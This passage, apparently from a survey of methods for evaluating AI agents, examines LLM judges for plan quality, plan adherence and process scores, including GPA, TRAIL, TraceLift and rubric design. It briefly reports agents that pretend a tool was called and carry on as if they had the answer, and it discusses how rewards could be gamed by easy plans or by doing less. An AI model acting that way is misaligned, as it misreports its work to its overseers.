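Under either rule, low adherence isn't always a fault, and rewarding high adherence could train an agent to stick to bad plans. The agent might also learn to revise its plan constantly, since a plan that covers only the next step is easy to follow. Oota and colleagues tested several ways of planning with three models on 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Agents that could revise the plan after each step completed 100% of their planned steps with every model. Agents that had to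 keep their first plan completed 86% to 93%. The revised plans were also shorter, at about four steps instead of six, so constant revision explains only part of the gap.

Adherence is also harder to check than it sounds. Two people read 100 ALFWorld trajectories and judged whether the actions kept the structure of the declared plan. They agreed on 71, for a kappa of only 0.35. A program that matches planned steps to actions by fixed rules agreed with the two people about as well as they agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. Part of the difficulty comes from the question itself, and a better judge wouldn't remove that part.

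### The hindsight problem

A judge that knows how a run ended may grade the plan by its outcome, which makes the plan score a second outcome score. Suppose an agent plans to download last month's exchange rates from a central bank's website, but the site is down that afternoon. A judge that has read the error message may write that the plan relied on an unreliable source, although nobody would have called it unreliable before the outage. Similarly, if the final table is correct, a judge may overlook that the plan had no step for checking it.

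The first version of *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) limits the framework to errors that the agent can control, so a request that a service refuses because of a rate limit doesn't count against the agent. The failed request can still affect how the judge assesses the plan.

Jia and colleagues give their plan judge the whole trajectory and instruct it to disregard the execution. Under their prompt, mentioning any action, tool output or final answer when judging the initial plan is an "immediate failure of your task." This rule restricts what the judge writes more than what influences its score. Because a language model's output depends on everything in its input, a crash in the trajectory can lead the judge to give the plan a 1 and justify the score with a weakness it would not have penalized in a plan that worked.

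One reason to include the trajectory is that the judge also scores revised plans, and assessing a revision requires information about what went wrong with the previous plan. For example, one fault described in the prompt is an "updated" plan that was identical to the original, although the agent had just failed to carry out its first two steps. The judge couldn't detect this fault from the initial plan alone.

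Oota and colleagues withhold the execution instead. Their plan judge gets only the goal, the tools that were available and the initial plan. It then considers six things:

- whether the plan covers every part of the goal
- whether it picks suitable tools
- whether those tools can do what the plan requires
- whether the steps are clear, necessary and in a logical order
- whether the plan uses information that the agent already has
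- whether it is reasonably efficient

The scale again runs from 0 to 3, but with separate descriptions for the two middle scores. A 2 means minor issues, and a 1 means omissions or mistakes that could prevent success. Gemma 4 judged the agents built on DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6, and DeepSeek-V4 judged those built on Gemma 4, so that no model graded its own plans. The two judges' scores were not pooled, since one judge might be stricter than the other.

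A judge that isn't shown the execution can't assess revised plans, and it may not see what the agent learned before it planned. For example, an agent might open the file of orders first and then plan to remove rows with the status "canceled". That spelling looks like a guess to a judge that hasn't seen the file.

Showing the judge only the plan and the part of the trajectory before it would deal with both problems. For a revised plan, that part would include the failure that prompted the revision, but not how the revision turned out. The drawback is that every plan would need a separate call to the judge.

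Neither team measured how much hindsight shifts plan scores, so the size of the effect is unknown. A simple test would be to score the same plans with and without the rest of the trajectory and check whether including it lowers the scores of plans from failed runs and raises the scores of plans from successful ones.

### When there is no plan to read

Many agents never write a plan down. The prompts used by Jia and colleagues tell the judge to look first for a section labelled as a plan, then for a plan in the agent's written reasoning or to-do list. If the judge finds neither, it must report that it cannot find a plan. It must not reconstruct one from the agent's actions, because those actions would always appear to follow it perfectly.

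Jia and colleagues left out the plan-quality and adherence judges in two of their three tests because the trajectories contained no explicit plans. Leaving the score blank is usually better than giving a low one, since the developer may not have recorded the plan. But under one of the prompts that a program later rewrote for them, a missing plan gets a 0, the same score as a plan that can't work. An average over many runs would then mix bad planning with missing records.

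A developer can require an agent to write a plan before it acts, but the agent may not follow it. Oota and colleagues had agents write a plan and then choose their actions one at a time, with the plan in view. By the rule-based check, the agents carried out the planned steps in order in 12% to 45% of runs on ALFWorld, Mind2Web (a test of website use) and SWE-bench Verified (a test of fixing software bugs). They did so in 42% to 68% of runs on WebArena, a second web test. Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they kept to plans of four or five steps in 37% to 50% of runs, but to plans of six or seven steps in only 5% to 21%. For agents like these, the plan being scored often doesn't describe what the agent did.

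### Six judges against one

Most of the evidence for the GPA judges comes from *TRAIL* (2025), a set of 148 trajectories in which experts marked the errors. 117 of them come from an agent system that answers questions from GAIA, a test that requires web research. In this system, a manager agent plans the work and delegates searches to a second agent. The other 31 trajectories come from a coding agent that fixes bugs. Jia and colleagues report that even the strongest models reached only 11% accuracy when *TRAIL* tested them on finding, locating and classifying the errors together.

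Jia and colleagues split the GAIA trajectories into a development half, which they used to write the prompts, and a test half of 59 trajectories with 281 labelled errors. Two annotators decided which of the six scores each error should affect, and a third checked their decisions. Many errors fitted more than one score, so the 281 test errors received 570 assignments.

The judges ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers compared them with the single judge from *TRAIL*, which looks for every kind of error in one pass. They ran that judge in its original form and again with a description of how the two agents work together. People then checked whether each judge identified each labelled error and whether it cited the right entry in the trajectory.

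| | Single judge | Single judge with description | Six judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found (of 281) | 151 (53.7%) | 154 (54.8%) | 267 (95.0%) |
| Errors located (of 281) | 87 (31.0%) | 138 (49.1%) | 241 (85.8%) |

The gap was widest for less serious errors. The six judges found 81% of the low-impact errors and 97% of the medium-impact ones, while the single judge found at most 30% and 44%. By subtraction, the six judges found all 129 high-impact errors, and the single judge found about three quarters of them.

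### Does splitting the judge explain the gain?

Jia and colleagues attribute the improvement to specialisation. They rule out the extra context in the specialists' prompts as the cause, because the single judge found only three more errors when it was given descriptions of the agents. But the specialists had other advantages. Their prompts contained examples of errors from the development half and required each specialist to go through the agents one by one. There were also six specialists, and an error counted as found if any of them reported it.

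The number of attempts alone could matter a great deal. If a single judge finds 54.8% of the errors each time and its misses are independent from run to run, the chance that six runs all miss a given error is

0.452⁶ ≈ 0.009,

so together they would find about 99%. Real runs of the same judge would often miss the same errors, so the true figure would lie somewhere between 55% and 99%. The specialists' 95% falls inside that range. Running the single judge six times, or giving it all six rubrics in one prompt, would show how much specialisation adds. Jia and colleagues did neither.

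Some evidence suggests that the specialists look for different things. The plan-quality and adherence judges agreed on which errors to flag at a rate close to chance, with a kappa of 0.05. The highest kappa between any two judges was 0.47, for efficiency and tool calling. Six copies of one judge would probably have agreed much more.

More judges also means more false alarms, so the 95% means little without the share of the suite's flags that were wrong. Jia and colleagues don't report that for the suite as a whole or for the single judge. They do report it for each specialist:

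| Judge | Labelled errors | Recall | Precision | Alpha over five runs | Same score as human | Correlation with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | 140 | 83% | 76% | 0.73 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| Tool calling | 128 | 97% | 88% | 0.88 | 72.5% | 0.71 |
| Execution efficiency | 119 | 93% | 76% | 0.93 | 35.6% | 0.62 |
| Tool selection | 104 | 97% | 65% | 0.91 | 86.8% | 0.90 |
| Plan adherence | 65 | 89% | 52% | 0.83 | 86.4% | 0.92 |
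| Plan quality | 14 | 71% | 37% | 0.63 | 69.5% | 0.67 |

These precision figures seem to measure something narrower than false alarms. Take the plan-quality judge. It found 10 of its 14 errors, and a precision of 37% means that it raised 27 flags, so it made 17 wrong flags and 4 misses. The published accuracy for this judge is 92.5%, and

1 − (17 + 4) / 281 = 0.925.

The calculation gives the published accuracy only if all 17 wrong flags were among the 281 labelled errors. It also reproduces the published accuracy of the other five judges. A "false positive" here is apparently a real error that the annotators had assigned to other scores. The figures don't seem to include flags on work that no expert had marked as faulty.

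Jia and colleagues defend the low precision by arguing that the experts' labels are incomplete. While checking the results, they saw the judges flag genuine errors that the experts had missed. They say that these flags count as false positives, so the true precision is probably higher than reported. The experts may well have missed some errors in long trajectories. But if the calculation above is right, the published figures leave out both these discoveries and the outright false alarms, so the true precision could be higher or lower. Having people check a random sample of all the flags would settle the matter.

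The 95% figure means that the six judges miss few of the errors on the experts' list. *Cortex Agent Evaluations*, a product page from Snowflake, where most of the GPA team works, describes the error detection as "similar to human capabilities". The study can't support that comparison, because nobody measured how many of the 281 errors another person would have found.

### Why plan errors are the weak spot

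The plan-quality judge has the lowest recall, precision and consistency of the six judges, and by far the least data. Its precision of 37% is based on only 27 flags, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 56%. It did better in the development half, with a precision of 68% and a recall of 88% on 17 errors.

The judge's precision was probably low because plan errors were rare. It wrongly flagged only 17 of the 267 other errors (6%), but those 17 still outnumber its 10 correct flags. The same judge would have higher precision with an agent that planned badly more often. Jia and colleagues attribute the low precision to the small sample, but a small sample makes a figure uncertain without biasing it downward.

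Still, in each of the 17 wrong flags, the judge apparently blamed the plan for an error that the annotators attributed to something else, which is the confusion a separate plan score is meant to prevent. Hindsight could be the cause, if the judge sees an action fail and then finds fault with the plan behind it. The data can't prove this, because the experts who marked the errors had also read the complete trajectories, so their labels may contain hindsight too. The border between plan errors and execution errors is also sometimes unclear. For example, the judge's prompt treats it as a plan fault if the plan doesn't say which tools to use, an omission that may lead the agent to use none. When an agent then answers from memory instead of searching, one reader might blame the plan and another the execution.

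### A judge that agrees with itself

The efficiency judge shows that a judge can score consistently and still often disagree with human scores. Over five runs its alpha was 0.934, the highest of the six judges, so it gave nearly the same scores every time. Yet it matched the human score on only 21 of 59 trajectories (35.6%), even though Jia and colleagues had made matches easier by merging scores 1 and 2 into a single level before comparing.

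On the original scale, 95% of the model's scores were within one point of the human's. Jia and colleagues suspect that it deducts points for errors that have little to do with efficiency, which makes it stricter than people are. Its correlation with the human scores was only 0.62, so the gap varies from one trajectory to the next, and a developer couldn't correct for it by adding a constant.

The paper's appendix reports a much better result for the same judge on the same half of the data, a kappa of 0.76 with human scores. Ordinary kappa can't be higher than raw agreement, so a kappa of 0.76 and an agreement of 35.6% can't describe the same comparison. The researchers may have given partial credit for near misses or grouped the scores differently, but they don't explain the difference.

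The human scores are a weak standard because one annotator scored the trajectories and another verified the scores, instead of both scoring independently. That may partly explain why the adherence judge's scores correlate so well with the human scores here (0.92), when two independent readers of ALFWorld trajectories could barely agree on a similar question.

A smaller test used 17 trajectories from Snowflake Intelligence, the company's data analysis agent, and told the judges to focus on whether the agent's database queries matched the user's request. The efficiency judge now matched the human score on 15 of the 17, and the logical-consistency judge on 13. The choice of model mattered as much as the rubric. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude Sonnet 4, the matches fell to 6 for efficiency and 5 for logical consistency, and with GPT-4.1 they were 14 and 5. A rubric's success with one model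 is therefore weak evidence that it will work with another. Snowflake changed the agent's design in response to the judges' reports, but Jia and colleagues don't say how much the agent improved.

### Letting a program rewrite the prompts

Writing instructions for every new agent by hand is slow, so Jia and colleagues tried two programs that rewrite a judge's prompt automatically. The first, GEPA, uses a language model to study where the judge went wrong and to propose better wording. Checking every new version by hand would have defeated the purpose, so another language model decided whether the judge had found each labelled error. This checker was stricter than people. With an identical prompt, it credited the tool-calling judge with 78.6% of its errors, compared with 96.9% under human review. The figures below are recall according to the checker, averaged over three runs:

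| Test and judge | Definitions only | Hand-written instructions added | Rewritten by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, plan quality | 33.3% | 52.4% | 76.2% |
| GAIA, logical consistency | 57.9% | 83.6% | 88.8% |
| Coding, tool calling | 70.8% | 55.5% | 84.7% |

For plan quality, the gain over hand-written instructions is about three more errors caught out of 14. In the coding test, the tool-calling judge did worse with hand-written instructions than with the definitions alone, which is a fair argument for automating the writing of instructions.

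Some of the new wording is specific and useful. The rewritten adherence prompt includes a warning that agents often print a request to a tool without calling the tool, then carry on as if they had the answer. The logical-consistency prompt grew from a few paragraphs into a twelve-part checklist. However, Jia and colleagues report only recall for the rewritten prompts, and a judge with a longer checklist will probably raise more flags, including wrong ones.

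Rewriting the prompts also affected the judges' consistency. In the coding test, alpha rose from 0.62 to 0.80 for the efficiency judge, but fell from 0.96 to 0.83 for the logical-consistency judge and from 0.83 to 0.54 for the tool-calling judge. Jia and colleagues then applied the second program, OpenEvolve, which repeatedly changes a prompt and favours the versions whose scores vary least from run to run. This raised the tool-calling judge's alpha to 0.74, still below its level before any rewriting. The improvement of up to 38% cited in the paper's abstract refers to this partial recovery. On GAIA, OpenEvolve started from the hand-written prompt, so the plan-quality judge's rise from 0.63 to 0.81 is a gain over the original.

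OpenEvolve rates a prompt on each trajectory by

1 / (1 + standard deviation) × penalty,

where the standard deviation comes from five repeated scores. The penalty is 1, meaning no deduction, if the average score stays within 0.2 of a reference score, and it falls to 0.5 if the average moves away by 0.5 or more. Halving a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the first factor only from 0.91 to 0.95, so moving away from the reference costs far more than steadier scoring can gain.

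The reference is the judge's own average over ten earlier runs with the starting prompt, though Jia and colleagues call it the ground truth. A judge that was too harsh at the start therefore matches this reference best by staying equally harsh. Under one rule in the rewritten plan-quality prompt, the judge must choose the lower range whenever it is unsure between two. This makes its scores more consistent, but no more likely to be right. Human scores would be a better reference, and Jia and colleagues had already collected them for all 117 GAIA trajectories.

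## What a process score measures

Two people can give the same action different scores without either being wrong, if one is judging whether the agent chose sensibly and the other is judging whether the choice worked. A rubric that defines the score only as "quality" from 0 to 10 leaves the judge to decide which of these to measure.

### Four meanings of a good score

A process score can track any of these:

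- soundness: whether the action was sensible given what the agent knew at the time
- contribution: whether the action made the final result better or worse
- usefulness: whether it helped whoever acts next
- appearance: whether it looks like good work

The four usually go together, but we can easily construct runs of the data science pipeline where they don't. Suppose the Modeler compares two prediction models on spare rows and picks the more accurate one, but the other happens to score higher on the test cases. In another run, the Data Engineer forgets to save the prepared test data, and the Analyst notices and rebuilds it from the raw table. In a third run, the Data Engineer sends the Modeler a clear, well-organised plan that relies on a software library, although an earlier error message showed that the library isn't installed.

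| | Soundness | Contribution | Usefulness | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible choice, bad luck | High | Negative | High | High |
| Forgotten file, rescued later | Low | About zero | Low | High, if the judge doesn't check the files |
| Fluent plan that nobody can use | Low | Zero or negative | None | High |

Marking down the unlucky Modeler would discourage a choice that usually helps. The problem shrinks over many runs, because the choice's average contribution is positive. But a coach reads one run at a time and can't tell from it how the same choice would usually turn out.

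By contrast, the forgotten file barely affected how well the run ended, so a score for contribution alone gives the Data Engineer little reason to be more careful. The Analyst in the next run may not notice that a file is missing.

Coaches often mix these meanings. For competition maths, Li and colleagues prompted their coach to judge how helpful an agent's output was to the whole system's success, given the agent's role and the information it had. That question combines soundness, contribution and usefulness. In a sample review, the coach gave 0.8 to a Problem Solver that was counting the rectangles inside a twelve-sided figure. The agent tested one of its assumptions against the example in the problem and found it false, but then dropped the correct idea along with it and got stuck. A score of 0.8 is defensible for careful reasoning but generous for usefulness, because the Code Executor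 received a draft without an answer.

*ClawTrack* (2026), which scores agents turn by turn, contains real examples of the same split between process and outcome. One agent got a perfect task score but a process score of only 0.38, because it spent turns 5 to 12 on irrelevant searches before it stumbled on the answer. Another agent failed completely, although its early turns kept to the goal and made good use of the available information. It was weak at checking results, and in the last turn it delivered an output it hadn't verified.

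Appearance is the least useful thing a process score can measure, and it misleads people too. In *GAUGE* (2026), a panel of people rated 150 transcripts of agents helping simulated users. The agent had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations that the panel rated as satisfying (5 or more out of 7). Satisfaction and success had a slightly negative correlation (−0.15). When the researchers deliberately degraded an agent in several ways, the panel's favorite version was the one whose transcript was cut off in the middle of the task. Language models that checked whether the conversation had resolved the task did better. The agent had failed in 20% of the conversations they accepted, compared with 40% of all conversations on the usual mix of tasks.

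### Does a better plan predict success?

A plan score is meant to measure soundness, so it needn't match the outcome of every run. But if sound plans help at all, they should succeed more often than unsound ones. Oota and colleagues tested this on the household tasks of ALFWorld, with a judge that saw the plan but not the execution. They compared five ways of planning:

- predefined: the agent writes a full plan and never changes it
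- sequential: it revises the rest of the plan after each step
- hierarchical: it splits the task into subgoals and hands them to workers
- search: it writes several competing plans, runs each from a fresh start, and lets a judge choose the best run
- plan as text: it writes a plan, which a general-purpose agent then has in view but is free to ignore

| | DeepSeek-V4: plan quality (of 3) | DeepSeek-V4: success | Qwen3.6: plan quality (of 3) | Qwen3.6: success |
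|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predefined | 2.75 | 55% | 2.44 | 56% |
| Sequential | 2.84 | 64% | 2.66 | 68% |
| Hierarchical | 2.72 | 85% | 2.82 | 74% |
| Search | 2.53 | 91% | 1.94 | 79% |
| Plan as text | 2.84 | 48% | 2.76 | 54% |

With both models, the search plans got the lowest scores and succeeded most often. The researchers also correlated plan scores with success across the 134 tasks, separately for each combination of two models, five ways of planning and two repetitions. Of the 20 correlations, eleven were negative. The largest was 0.181, which means that plan scores accounted for about 3% of the variation in success in that case. If scores and success were unrelated, about one correlation in 20 would still be beyond 0.17 in either direction, and exactly one was.

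The scores are bunched near the top, which shrinks correlations, but only to a limited extent. Suppose that 84% of the sequential plans got a 3 and the rest got a 2, which matches DeepSeek-V4's average of 2.84. If the better plans succeeded 67% of the time and the worse ones 47%, the correlation would be only 0.15. With the scores split evenly between 2 and 3, the same 20-point gap would give 0.21. So bunching could hide a moderate link but is unlikely to hide a strong one. The two highest correlations, 0.158 and 0.181, did come from Qwen3.6's search plans, whose scores averaged 1.94 and so had the most room to vary.

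This objection applies only to the correlations. The problem with comparing ways of planning is that search gets more attempts. With search, DeepSeek-V4 wrote and ran an average of 3.3 competing plans per task. To check how much this mattered, the researchers ran an agent without a plan three times per task and had the same kind of judge pick one run. DeepSeek-V4's success rose from 44% to 53%, far below its result with search. Qwen3.6 reached 66%. It would have reached 76%, close to its 80% with search, if the judge had always picked a successful run when there was one.

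A fairer test would give the extra attempts to an agent that also plans. With hierarchical plans and three attempts, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded at least once on 96% of tasks. Search succeeded on fewer, although it had to rely on its judge to choose among its attempts. Extra attempts could therefore explain search's lead over hierarchical plans, but not why DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans beat its sequential plans by 21 points with one attempt each, despite a slightly lower score.

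The rubric may also be unfair to plans that involve a search. One sample plan for heating a tomato has a path for finding it in the fridge and another for finding it on the countertop. The agent will need only one of them, and the judge's instructions treat redundant steps as a flaw. But the plan is written before the tomato has been found, so it makes sense to include both paths.

The table also compares whole systems, not just plans. DeepSeek-V4's sequential plans and its plans as text have the same average score, but their success rates differ by 16 points, so much of that difference must come from how the agent carries out the plan. Qwen3.6's predefined, sequential and hierarchical plans, which each get one attempt, rank in the same order for quality and success, but with only three plan types that could easily be chance.

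A third possible explanation for the weak correlations is that the judge scores plans poorly. Oota and colleagues had people check the program that compares plans with actions, but report no such check of the plan-quality scores. The safest conclusion is that this judge's plan scores barely predict which ALFWorld tasks will succeed. The correlations might be stronger with a better judge or on tasks with more bad plans.

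Scores that cover both the plan and its execution correlate more strongly with task success than scores of the plan alone. In *ClawTrack*, process quality has a correlation of 0.47 with task success, so it explains only about 22% of the variation. A stronger correlation is expected when the judge can read what the agent did, including whether it checked its results. Part of the correlation may also come from the judge's hindsight, or from pooling many runs of strong and weak agents, since strong agents tend to have better habits and succeed more often.

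### Keeping to a plan and completing it

A plan score can also fail to predict success because the agent doesn't follow the plan. Agents that had the plan only as text often strayed from its declared structure, especially when the plan was hierarchical. On ALFWorld, agents built on Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 kept the structure of 31% and 49% of their sequential plans, but 5% and 1% of their hierarchical ones. The hierarchical plans were about twice as long, which probably explains part of the gap.

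The structure check and plan adherence measure different things. An agent passes the structure check only if every planned step that can be matched to an action appears in the declared order. Extra actions are allowed, so an agent that looks on a second countertop before it finds the mug still passes. Adherence, in these experiments, is the share of planned steps that the agent completes within its limit of 24 moves. An agent that does five of six steps in order fails the structure check but has an adherence of 83%. An agent can also pass the structure check with adherence below 100%, because the check counts an attempted step even if the attempt has no effect.

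Software that enforces a plan's structure doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes the plan. On SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test, DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans averaged 13.7 steps, of which the agent completed two. Adherence was 16%, and the agent completed the whole plan on 0.5% of tasks. Yet DeepSeek-V4 fixed the most bugs with hierarchical plans, 44% compared with 40% for sequential plans, which had 100% adherence. Qwen3.6 showed the same pattern. It fixed 33% of bugs with hierarchical plans, at 27% adherence, and 24% with sequential plans, at 100% adherence.

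The adherence figures for this test come from a single repetition, but the gaps are large, probably because a detailed plan contains many steps that the agent doesn't end up needing. A coach that rewarded adherence here would steer agents towards short plans that are easy to complete and away from the plans that fixed more bugs.

### Scoring reasoning by how much it helps

If reading a plan is a poor way to judge its value, a developer can give the plan to the model that will use it and measure the difference it makes. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called TraceLift. One model, the planner, reads a maths or programming problem and writes out its reasoning. A second model, the executor, reads the problem and the reasoning and produces the final answer or program, which a checker marks as right or wrong. Training changes only the planner's weights.

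During training, the executor tries each problem three times with the reasoning and three times without it. The gain in its success rate is the uplift:

uplift = success rate with the reasoning − success rate without it

The planner's reward combines the uplift with the outcome and a quality score from 0 to 1:

reward = 0.5 × outcome + 0.5 × quality × uplift

If the executor succeeds in one of three tries without the reasoning and two of three with it, the uplift is 0.33. With a quality score of 0.9 and a correct answer, the reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.33 ≈ 0.65. A fluent plan that the executor can't use has an uplift of zero or less, so its quality score doesn't raise the reward. If the plan misleads the executor, the uplift is negative, and a higher quality score makes the penalty larger.

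The quality score comes from a reward model that Han and colleagues trained on 6,000 problems. Each problem had a sound piece of reasoning and several copies with deliberate errors, such as a wrong operation or a missing case. On 299 held-out maths problems, the reward model scored the sound version above a flawed copy in 99% of comparisons. The test errors were of the same seven kinds as the training errors, so the result doesn't show how well the model would catch other mistakes.

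One of the paper's case studies shows why quality alone isn't enough. The planner must explain how to compute Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the previous two. The textbook definition is correct, but if the executor turns it directly into code, the code recalculates the same values repeatedly and runs out of time. After TraceLift training, the planner told the executor to keep the last two numbers and update them in a loop.

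The results below are percentages averaged over three training runs, for four programming tests and four maths tests. The middle column shows ordinary training, where the reward depends only on whether the executor's result is correct.

| Model and subject | Untrained | Outcome only | TraceLift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 50.5 | 52.3 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 46.5 | 64.7 | 69.2 |
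| Llama3.1-8B, programming | 25.8 | 32.5 | 34.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B, maths | 12.7 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, programming | 64.7 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 71.2 | 71.5 | 72.3 |

TraceLift beat outcome-only training in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 4.5 points. The largest gain came largely from SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, where accuracy rose from 69% to 90%. These runs trained a small set of added weights. When the researchers trained all of Qwen2.5-7B's weights, outcome-only training did much better on SVAMP, and TraceLift's overall lead in maths shrank to 1.8 points. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the gains in programming, since late in training TraceLift's reasoning averaged 136 tokens, compared with 166 for the outcome-only version.

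Han and colleagues also removed parts of the reward, using Qwen2.5-7B on programming. Adding the quality score without multiplying it by uplift gave 51.6%, slightly worse than rewarding outcome alone. Keeping only quality times uplift gave 52.7%. The full reward, which measures uplift over three tries, gave 54.9%. Its advantage is less certain because changing the number of tries made almost as much difference as removing parts of the reward. One try gave 53.8% and five gave 53.2%. Five tries should measure uplift more accurately than three. Han and colleagues suggest that five made the signal too smooth, but noise between training runs is at least as likely an explanation for the lower score. The main results use three tries, the setting that did best on these same tests, so they may somewhat overstate the lead in programming.

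Uplift measures usefulness and contribution together, and repeated tries reduce the role of the executor's luck. Its main limitation is that it depends on the executor. A sound plan gets no credit if the executor would have solved the problem without it or can't carry it out. Measuring uplift also requires checking the result and restarting from the same point, which is easy for a maths problem but hard for an agent that has already sent an email. The planner in these experiments writes one piece of reasoning and never receives a tool result, so the evidence for longer agent runs is indirect.

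### When a judge gives everything the same score

To avoid the expense of training a separate reward model, Han and colleagues tried using a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the same rubric instead. Of 600 logged scores, 573 were a perfect 1.0. The planner trained with these scores reached 51.5% on programming, about the same as with outcome-only training and below TraceLift's 54.9%.

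TraceLift trains its planner with GRPO, which compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same problem. If a judge gives all four attempts at a problem 0.9, every score equals the average, so the planner would learn nothing from a reward made of these scores alone.

In TraceLift, the judge's score is only one part of the reward, but a constant score still adds no information. Suppose that the executor succeeds 40% of the time without any reasoning, and that the judge gives all four pieces of reasoning a 1.0. Using the executor's true success rates, the rewards are:

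| Reasoning | Success rate | Uplift | Judge's score | Reward | Advantage | Advantage from success rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | +1.34 | +1.34 |
| B | 0.6 | +0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.34 | −1.34 |

The last two columns are identical because the judge's score only rescales the rewards and shifts them all by the same amount. Subtracting the average removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Any other positive constant would give the same result. The extra executor runs can still make the estimate of each success rate less noisy, but the judge doesn't contribute to that benefit.

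Han and colleagues extend the argument to scores that are nearly constant, but there it holds only when the success rates differ enough to outweigh the small differences between the judge's scores. If all four pieces of reasoning help equally, the judge's scores alone determine their order, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies tiny differences. Scores of 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9 would then give advantages of +0.58 three times and −1.73 once, as if the last piece were far worse. If the 0.9 was a random error by the judge, the planner would be learning from noise.

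If all scores were equal in MAPPA, Li and colleagues' method, little would distinguish the actions except the advantage that its sums give to early ones. Before using a judge for training, a developer should therefore check how much its scores vary among attempts at the same task. An average plan score of 2.84 out of 3 is a warning sign because it leaves little room for variation.

### Tracing an outcome backwards

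Measuring uplift takes many extra runs. Li and colleagues propose estimating contribution from a single run, using a method they call reward backpropagation. They argue that a coach that knows the outcome can look for the mistakes that affected it, while one that doesn't has to criticise everything that could be better, including matters of taste.

The coach would go through the run twice. In the first pass, it would score each action in order for soundness, without knowing how the run ended. In the second, it would start from the outcome and estimate how much of that outcome the last action explains. It would give the action that share of the credit or blame, then repeat the process on the action before it with whatever remains unexplained, until it reached the start.

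Suppose the pipeline ends without predictions because nobody saved X_test.pkl. The coach might write that the Analyst's code crashed on a missing file, and that the Analyst deserves a little blame for not checking the file list. The rest of the blame passes to the Modeler, which never needed the file and gets none. It then reaches the Data Engineer, whose job was to save the file and who gets most of it. Li and colleagues describe the "subtraction" at each step as an explanation in words, not as arithmetic. At the end, each action's reward is a weighted sum:

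reward = α × soundness score + β × share of the outcome

The developer chooses the weights α and β, and the shares should add up to roughly the value of the whole outcome.

This would handle the rescued run well, since the Analyst would get credit for rebuilding the file and the Data Engineer would still get a low soundness score for forgetting it. Bad luck is harder to handle, because if the shares must add up to the whole outcome, some agent has to be blamed for a test set that happened to favour the other model. That agent would most likely be the Modeler, even though it chose sensibly. Li and colleagues count it as an advantage that good actions in failed runs can get negative shares, but when the cause is luck, a negative share penalises a sound decision. Allowing the coach to leave part of the outcome unassigned would help.

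Because the coach works backwards, it also considers the later agents' actions first when explaining a failure. If it finds a plausible but wrong explanation in the Analyst's code, it may never examine the Data Engineer's code closely.

Li and colleagues list the idea as future work and have not tested it. An easy first test would be to plant a known fault in one agent's work, such as a deleted file or a mislabelled column, and count how often that agent is assigned most of the blame.

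## How scoring rubrics are built

Most design choices in a rubric settle something the judge would otherwise have to decide, such as what to look at or how much each fault should lower the score.

### One faulty step under three rubrics

Suppose a Data Engineer agent prepares a table of bicycle rentals so that another agent can predict demand. It adds two useful columns, the hour of the day and whether the day is a holiday. But it made its list of columns to keep before adding these two, so the software drops both without an error message, as in the earlier stroke example. The rest of the work is sound.

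With a single score from 0 to 10, a judge that misses the fault might give a 9, and one that notices it might give a 7. A checklist of yes-or-no items tells the judge where to look:

| Item | Met? | Equal points | Weighted points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code runs without errors | Yes | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| All the required files exist | Yes | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| The training and test tables get the same treatment | Yes | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
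| The agent fills gaps in the data sensibly | Yes | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| The saved tables contain every column the agent created | No | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| **Total** | | **8** | **7** |

In the weighted version, the total also can't exceed 4 if the last item fails. The same step therefore gets 7 from an attentive judge giving a single score, 8 from the plain checklist and 4 from the weighted one. A flawless version would get about 9 as a single score and 10 from either checklist, so the fault lowers the score by about 2 points with the single score, 2 with the plain checklist and 6 with the weighted one. In training, this difference matters more than the score itself, because the program compares each score with an average.

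The last item makes the judge compare two lists of column names, which it might never do when giving a general score. But somebody has to think of that item in advance. If all items are worth the same number of points, losing two columns counts as no worse than leaving a few gaps unfilled. Weighting the items corrects this, but the developer has to choose the weights, usually without much evidence.

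A veto prevents a step with a serious failure from scoring high by passing four easy items, but it also makes the judge's mistakes affect the score more. If the judge wrongly fails a flawless step on the last item, the step loses 6 points with the veto, compared with 2 when all items are worth the same.

The checklist also has a loophole. An agent that adds no columns passes the last item automatically and gets 10, more than the agent that tried. Marking the item "not applicable" and rescaling the total also gives 10. The developer could instead require at least one new column that is likely to improve the predictions, but then the judge has to assess quality again.

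### Choosing the dimensions

Separate dimensions stop a good final answer from hiding poor planning. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Bench*, test agents on tasks that need many online tools, such as planning a camping trip from map, weather and park data. A judge scores six dimensions from 1 to 10:

- whether the agent fulfilled the task
- whether tool results support its claims
- whether it chose suitable tools
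- whether it gave them accurate inputs
- whether it respected dependencies between tools
- whether it worked efficiently, for example by running independent requests in parallel

Ordinary programs check whether each tool exists, whether the input has the right format and whether the request succeeds. Programs can settle these questions, so having a language model judge them could only add errors.

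Some dimensions are harder to judge than others. *AdaPlanBench* (2026) compares the average score of three judges with human scores on eight dimensions of planning. The scores matched exactly in at least 60% of cases on six dimensions, but less often on physical plausibility and effectiveness, perhaps because both require the judge to predict what would happen in the world.

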